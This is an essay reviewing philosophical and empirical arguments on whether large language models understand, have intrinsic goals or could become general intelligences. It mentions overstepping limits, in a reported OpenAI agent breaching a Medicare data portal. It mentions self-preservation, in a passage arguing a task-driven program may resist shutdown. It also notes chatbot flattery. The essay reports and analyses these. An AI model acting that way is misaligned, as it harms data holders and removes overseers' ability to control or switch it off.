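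Hayles also uses Peirce's categories against the sceptics. An LLM represents words as long lists of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. Leif Weatherby, who moderated the debate, and Brian Justie had argued that these lists work like indices, and Hayles adds that indices, according to Deacon's own papers, are the signs that directly provide information. The lists relate words such as "smoke" and "fire" to each other, whereas actual smoke is an index of fire itself. But people write about smoke and fire together because they occur together. Text can therefore carry information about the world at second hand, just as a temperature copied from a thermometer into a notebook still informs a reader about the weather. However, a model cannot check the text against the world, as someone with a thermometer could. Hayles calls the resulting weakness, which includes invented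 references, a "systemic fragility of reference".

Hayles's own experiment is less persuasive. In October 2024 Hayles questioned ChatGPT, running the already dated GPT-3.5, about Henry James's *The Figure in the Carpet*, in which a critic searches for the secret of a novelist's work and never finds it. In one session it mistakenly called the critic by the novelist's name. In another it analysed the story's treatment of the self well enough that Hayles would have given a student an A. Hayles concludes that LLMs have "beyond doubt" modelled human motives in extensive and complex ways. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a few sessions about a story on which critics have published so much. Later models are far stronger, but better answers would not settle the matter with Deacon, because his argument never depended on models answering badly.

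### Taking part in a conversation

Enactivists ask for more than Hayles does. They require linguistic agency, which means using language as a vulnerable, embodied participant for whom the exchange has consequences. Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann argue in *Large Models of What?* (2024) that this takes embodiment, participation and precariousness, and that LLMs lack all three. For example, someone who apologizes to a friend may blush, has to respond to how the friend takes it, and could lose the friendship. A chatbot has no friendship to lose, though it may word the apology better.

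Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, test LLMs against three conditions for autonomous agency:

- **Individuality.** An agent produces and maintains itself by its own activity. An LLM's conversations do not build it, or even directly affect it.
- **Normativity.** An agent generates its own norms or goals. An LLM's training reduces a measure of error that developers chose.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** An agent is the origin and sustained source of its dealings with its environment. LLMs fail this only in part. A chatbot waits for a prompt, but developers can also set a model up to carry on with a long task by itself.

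Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that LLMs are capable, citing medical studies in which models often outperformed average specialists at specific tasks. They warn that dismissing LLMs as "stochastic parrots" hides both their dangers and their benefits. They call an LLM a "library-that-talks": its text has the structure of purposeful speech because the model learned from what purposeful people wrote, but it has no purposes of its own.

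This argument resembles Deacon's but does not derive from *Incomplete Nature*. Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set out the three conditions in 2009, two years before the book appeared, and Cuffari and colleagues connect the underlying idea of autonomy with Jonas and Varela. The individuality condition is very close to the minimal self that Deacon finds in the autogen. Birhane and McGann's requirements are also enactivist, and their argument does not depend on the autogen or Peirce's signs.

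Cuffari and colleagues examine what is happening when millions of people talk to LLMs, if an LLM is not a participant. In the enactivist theory of "participatory sense-making", people create meaning together through interactions that neither side fully controls. The theory requires at least two autonomous agents, so strictly speaking a chat with an LLM does not qualify. But people readily do extra interpretive work for things that cannot contribute equally. For example, some users of automated insulin pumps have spoken on the device's behalf.

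Cuffari and colleagues use the term "susceptive sense-making" for interactions with LLMs, in which the human does more of the meaning-making and meets less resistance. A friend who hears about the same problem for the eleventh time may get tired or worried and may try to gently suggest another view of it, whereas a chatbot can keep up the same tone indefinitely. They regard this lack of resistance as a loss because, in enactivist theory, people learn and change by dealing with others who have needs of their own. Users also pick up the chatbot's ways of speaking, which originally came from human language.

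However, some of the friction depends on how a chatbot is designed. Cuffari and colleagues note that users can set a chatbot to disagree with them, and that developers have worked to reduce flattery since it became conspicuous in OpenAI's GPT-4o. A chatbot that challenged its users well might help them more than an agreeable friend would, but that would not make it more autonomous. Whether chatbots are good company is therefore a separate question from whether they understand.

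### Meaning in public language

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2024) asks whether the text that LLMs produce is meaningful, leaving aside intelligence and consciousness. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand has not used the sentence. Grindrod agrees with the sceptics that LLMs probably have no meaningful mental states of their own, but denies that this makes their output like the ant's. Words belong to a language that existed before any particular speaker, and Grindrod argues that an LLM can use them meaningfully by depending on that language.

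Grindrod supports this with two theories. Gareth Evans held that some people keep a name in use because they know its bearer, while others borrow it, as everyone alive today borrows "Aristotle". On this theory, LLMs can borrow names but cannot keep them in use the way people who know the bearer do. Ruth Millikan explains a word's meaning by the function that has kept people using it. Like Deacon, she ties meaning to function, but in her theory the function belongs to the word and its history, so it doesn't depend on the speaker's survival.

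Grindrod disagrees with Pourdavood and colleagues about whether text that nobody reads is meaningful. If an LLM writes a storm warning overnight and the file is lost before anyone reads it, Pourdavood and colleagues would say the warning never became meaningful, because no person interpreted it, whereas Grindrod would say it was meaningful as soon as the model produced it. An unopened letter is meaningful, which favours Grindrod's view, although a letter has a writer who meant it. Even if Grindrod is right, producing a meaningful sentence does not show understanding, since a receptionist can accurately pass on an engineer's message without understanding it.

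Whether an LLM understands its own words depends partly on what goes on inside it. The writer Ted Chiang compared LLMs to a "blurry JPEG" of the web, an image similar to the "fossils" of Pourdavood and colleagues. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that compression doesn't rule out representation, since a model may come to form representations by compressing text. It cites experiments in which models succeeded at tasks where a blurry copy of old text would be little help. In some, models inferred links in causal graphs that they had not seen, and in others they applied abstract grammatical rules to rare sentence structures.

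*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) adds that LLMs learn the simplified model of the world that people hold and express in writing, not the physical world itself. Hayles's statement that an LLM has a model only of language therefore seems too strong. Pourdavood and colleagues could accept this, since they already say that LLMs preserve the patterns of human culture. However, these patterns are organized well enough to support new inferences.

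Deacon denies that LLMs know, want or care about anything, and this evidence bears only on knowing. He can reply that an internal state represents something only for an interpreter whose own existence is at stake. No finding about a model's internals could refute that reply, so it cannot be used to predict which questions a model will answer correctly.

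## Do these arguments rule out artificial general intelligence?

Johannes Jaeger's argument, unlike Deacon's, includes predictions about what machines will be able to do. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he argues that developers are extremely unlikely to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) with current kinds of algorithms. He calls superintelligence an "unrealistic myth".

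Definitions of AGI differ, and Jaeger's is demanding. He takes a list of seven abilities from Herbert Roitblat's book *Algorithms Are Not Enough* (2020): reasoning, solving problems, learning, using common sense, setting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguity, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. Jaeger thinks programmers can formalize only reasoning, problem solving, and some kinds of learning. Because the list includes setting one's own goals, part of his conclusion follows from the definition. A machine that could do every human job, but only when someone asked, would not count as AGI under this definition.

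Some of Jaeger's reasons, such as the intrinsic goals of organisms and the large world they live in, reappear in the 2024 article with Vervaeke and others. The 2023 paper also argues that a cell does not separate hardware from software as a computer does. Engineers keep the two as separate as possible, so one computer can run any program, and anyone can delete a program and load it again without harming it. In a cell, the genes specify the enzymes that read them, and those enzymes fold into working shape only under conditions that the whole cell maintains.

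In Jaeger's view, a robot body would not solve this, because engineers would still supply the sensors and motors. The program would have to make its own hardware for its own purposes. He therefore expects that if AGI ever comes, it will come from a biological laboratory. He cites Deacon on constraints and on how a living system determines its own behaviour, but his argument about hardware and software rests mainly on Rosen, Pattee and Hofmeyr.

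Jaeger proposes replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry", meaning behaviour that imitates agency without having it. He advises people to worry about the deceptive and dangerous uses of today's narrow systems, and wants regulation and designs that make machines easy to tell from people. In a July 2026 podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, he suggested making users address the machine as "computer", as the crew do in *Star Trek*.

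### An engine block and a coconut

An earlier paper, *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022), gives a more specific reason why algorithms should fail. Its argument is based on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to an agent with goals. Deacon and Kalevi Kull were the paper's two reviewers.

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue in "How Organisms Come to Know the World" (2022) that no system equivalent to a Turing machine can fully attain AGI, with or without a robot body. Their main example is an engine block, which can power a car, serve as a tractor chassis, hold down papers or crack a coconut on one of its corners. Nobody can list all its uses in advance or deduce one from another, since nothing about holding down papers implies cracking coconuts. An algorithm, they argue, only draws out what its starting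 categories already contain. It therefore cannot find a really new use for a thing, the way a person does when plugging a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some tape.

However, Roli and colleagues admit that a planning program could work out the coconut trick if it were given the facts that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. These facts all appear in a language model's training text. The model doesn't need a list of uses if it can combine facts about properties, and the person with the leaking ceiling may not be doing anything more than that.

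Roli and colleagues also claim that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so none of its actions come from the "historicity of internal organization". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replied that a language model has plenty of this historicity, in its trained weights and in the text of the current conversation. That is a good answer if the phrase just means memory, but Roli and colleagues also mean that an organism's own activity produced its present organization, whereas developers ran the training that produced the model's weights.

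### Goals and abilities

Jaeger argues that machines have no intrinsic goals and will therefore fail at open-ended tasks. Jaeger writes that algorithms cannot compete with people where a situation requires common sense, involves an ill-defined problem or calls for a change of frame. The results of 2026 count heavily against this claim about what machines can do. Test scores do not bear on the separate claim that machines have no intrinsic goals, which concerns what a machine is.

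Mathematics is a good test because Roli and colleagues chose it. They cite Andrew Wiles, who compared proving Fermat's last theorem to stumbling around a dark room until one finds the light switch, and they say that such an insight "is not algorithmic". In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI explained in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" that the result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

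Jaeger could answer that mathematics is a small world, in which the conjecture has an exact statement and a computer can check each step. The 2023 paper already lists intricate proofs with many steps among the things algorithms do better than people. But the models also had to find out which ideas were worth trying, because a program that generated every possible proof and checked them one by one would never finish. Either an algorithm had an insight or a famous problem did not need one, and in both cases a machine found the proof without non-algorithmic insight.

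Research is a harder test because researchers have to decide which questions to ask and what an odd result means. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still chose the overall aim and supervised the work, so the estimate does not show that Claude has goals of its own. It does suggest that a system can lead fairly open-ended work without having such goals.

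In the July interview, Jaeger granted that current AI shows plenty of intelligence if intelligence means solving problems. He said machines lack judgement because nothing is good or bad for them. He also said that models were "plateauing" and that nobody had made any progress on the frame problem since the 1950s. The October proof is hard to reconcile with a plateau. Jaeger added that his case is logical rather than empirical, because the limits follow from how the machines are designed. That may protect the claim about intrinsic goals from contrary evidence, but then the argument gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at any particular task.

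### Does harm require intrinsic goals?

Jaeger argues that because algorithms lack agency, they will depend on people to mediate their effects on the world. He therefore considers an autonomous AGI "running free" extremely unlikely, and thinks we should instead pay attention to how narrow AI affects human behaviour.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026), the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

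This agent could have acted as it did without wanting anything in Deacon's sense or Jaeger's, because a system that is given a task and left to choose the steps can choose a harmful one. The same reasoning applies to self-preservation. A program with no drive to persist may still act to avoid being switched off if that would prevent it from finishing its task. Unlike an organism, which protects itself for its own sake, the program would do so only to finish the task, but an engineer trying to switch it off would face much the same problem either way.

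Jaeger's view of responsibility is more convincing. If the agent has no interests, it makes no sense to blame or punish it, and responsibility stays with the people who built and deployed it. His division between narrow tools and true agents is less useful, because a system that has broad abilities, acts for hours without supervision and has no interests of its own fits neither category well. A regulator who took "no true agency" to mean "no autonomous action" would have been badly prepared for the Medicare breach.

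### A classifier with an energy budget

Some engineers have tried to supply what the critics say is missing. *Teleodynamic Learning* (ter Horst and Zambrano, 2026) takes its title from Deacon and describes a program that learns to classify examples by building up logical rules.

The program has an internal quantity called energy. Correct predictions replenish it, and changing the set of rules uses it up. For each example, the program compares several possible actions, such as adding a rule, combining rules or doing nothing, and gives each action *a* a score:

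*J*(*a*) = *L*(*s′*, *x*, *y*) + *λ*₁Δ*C* + *λ*₂Δ*E*

Here *L* is the prediction error on the current example, with input *x* and correct label *y*, after the action puts the program in state *s′*. Δ*C* is the complexity the action adds, Δ*E* is the energy it uses, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are the weights on these two terms. The program takes the action with the lowest score. Suppose a new rule would reduce the error from 0.40 to 0.25, but the weighted complexity and energy terms would add 0.10 each. Adding the rule would score 0.45, while doing nothing scores 0.40, so the program does not add it. The set of rules therefore stops growing without anyone fixing its size beforehand, while the program continues to adjust the numbers attached to each rule.

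The program reached 93.3% accuracy on Iris, a classic set of measurements of 150 flowers from three species. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 91.1%. If the test used 45 of the flowers, a common split, the difference is a single flower. Ter Horst and Zambrano don't claim record performance and say they chose small data sets to study how the learning unfolds.

They claim that the program follows Deacon's three levels. Ordinary parameter adjustment corresponds to the thermodynamic level, the growth of new rules to self-organization, and the energy link between these two processes to teleodynamics. They say the beneficiary is the set of rules, because rules that predict well survive.

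By Deacon's criterion, a program with an energy variable represents a teleodynamic system but is not one itself. The energy is a number in memory. Programmers decided that correct predictions would increase it, and people supplied the labels that determine which predictions are correct. Whether the number rises or falls to zero has no effect on whether the computer keeps running. The autogen's catalysts and shell, by contrast, physically hold together the system that produces them. The energy variable may still be a good way to stop a program from growing too complicated, but that benefits its users rather than the program.

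### An agent that can die

In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) turn Birhane and McGann's three requirements of embodiment, participation and precariousness into tests for artificial systems, and build a simulated agent to pass them.

The agent begins with 350 points of health, which can only go down. In each encounter, a scripted partner makes a request in a polite or businesslike style. The agent can refuse silently, refuse and appeal for protection, answer and appeal, or answer and propose an exchange. Answering reduces health more than refusing does. If the partner then protects the agent, the agent takes no damage from its surroundings in that encounter. Damage gets worse as health declines, and the agent dies when its health reaches zero.

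The agent keeps a record of which words led which partners to protect it. It uses the record to estimate how each option would affect its remaining life, and tends to pick the best one. In one simulated society, polite partners usually responded to appeals and businesslike partners to offers of exchange. Another society had the reverse pattern, and agents there learned the opposite habits.

Chen and Chen then took 200 experienced agents in each of two runs and continued each agent's life under different conditions. In one, damage was permanent. In another, the program restored the agent's health after every round. Under both conditions, choosing the right kind of answer made the partner about 30 percentage points more likely to protect the agent, which saved health within the round. This benefit carried over to the next round when damage was permanent, but not when health was restored. With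 permanent damage, agents that used what they had learned about styles and partners survived about one round longer, out of a maximum of 40, than copies that ignored it.

The reset result follows from the design, since restoring everyone's health removes any difference in health. The agents' behavior after the reset is more informative. They still matched their words to their partners and still did better on an external score that counted protection and subtracted a penalty for speaking. Having a life at stake changed what good choices were worth to the agents, but they kept making those choices without it. This small experiment fits the larger results of 2026, in which ability and stakes were also separable.

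The agent also fails to meet Deacon's criterion. Its death is a rule that the programmers wrote, and its health does not hold anything together. An autogen needs no such rule because it ends when it falls apart. The experiment also depended on saving each agent and running several futures from the same moment, and an agent that others can restore from a saved copy is not very precarious. Chen and Chen acknowledge that self-production and organizational closure are a different and stronger target. Six earlier systems already meet their looser definition, including one in which simulated characters negotiate over scarce resources and can starve.

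They next propose using a physical body that can be irreversibly damaged. The losses would then be real, but a robot that wears out still doesn't make its own parts. Jaeger does not consider a machine that makes its own parts impossible, but told the Brain Inspired podcast that it would need a radically different design and that nobody was actively working on one.

### Agency by degrees

The biologist Michael Levin rejects the search for a dividing line. In a 2025 conversation with Deacon, summarized in Footnotes2Plato's *Goals Go All the Way Down*, Levin pointed out that even models of simple gene networks can learn. He also held that any system capable of error already has a norm. On this view, purpose grows gradually from very simple beginnings and does not begin with life.

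Deacon answered by asking who benefits. A trainer can reward a single-celled paramecium, but for Deacon the reward means something only because the paramecium itself can do well or badly. In a comment under the summary, Levin emphasized the observer instead. He wrote that almost anyone can see agency in a complex animal, but noticing it in simple chemical reactions or sorting algorithms takes hard work.

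Levin's approach has a practical advantage, because researchers using it find out by experiment which methods of influencing a system work, whether the system is a cell or a program. It is weaker on Deacon's question. When a sorting algorithm puts 7 before 5, it makes a mistake by the standard of whoever wanted the list in order. Levin would have to show that something also goes wrong for the algorithm.

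López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, accept that agency comes in degrees but retain the requirement of self-production. They replace the yes-or-no question with four conditions:

- **Autonomy.** The system regenerates the constraints it depends on.
- **Goal-directedness.** It tends to return to states in which it can survive.
- **Agency.** It uses its own anticipation of the future to change how it deals with its surroundings.
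- **Open-endedness.** It can create new ways of sensing and acting, and so change what matters to it.

A system does not have to pass through all of these stages. In this scheme, the autogen can maintain its own constraints but falls short of agency because it has no developed means of sensing and responding to its surroundings. Deacon credits it with more, since he finds a minimal self in it.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose six measures. One measures what share of the parts that connect a signal to its effect, such as a cell's receptors, the system makes or maintains for itself, giving more weight to the parts that matter most for survival. A robot that relied equally on four such parts and made one of them would score 0.25. Another tests whether a system's internal states help predict its actions once an observer knows its history and surroundings, and whether disturbing those states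 makes the actions less successful. A third divides improvement in skill by the data, energy and time used, and counts the improvement only while the system remains viable.

López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a profile, rather than a single number, that scores ability and self-production separately, whereas Jaeger's definition of AGI combines them. A conventional machine might score high on skill and low on making its own parts. They judge that current AI lacks any viability of its own, but they allow for the possibility of "neomachines", built systems that partly produce and revise their own means of sensing and acting. They offer the measures partly as a reply to DiFrisco and Gawne's complaint that agency has no research programme. The article gives the profiles they expect for slime moulds, living robots and brains, but they have not yet measured any.

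Much will depend on where an investigator draws the boundary of a system. Claude now does some of the research used to build later models, so these systems contribute to their own production. Claude alone would still score very low on self-production, since people supply its chips and power. A larger system that includes Anthropic's staff and suppliers comes much closer to maintaining itself, but mainly because it contains living people. López-Díaz and Gershenson ask investigators to declare the boundary beforehand and to check whether the result holds under a different choice.
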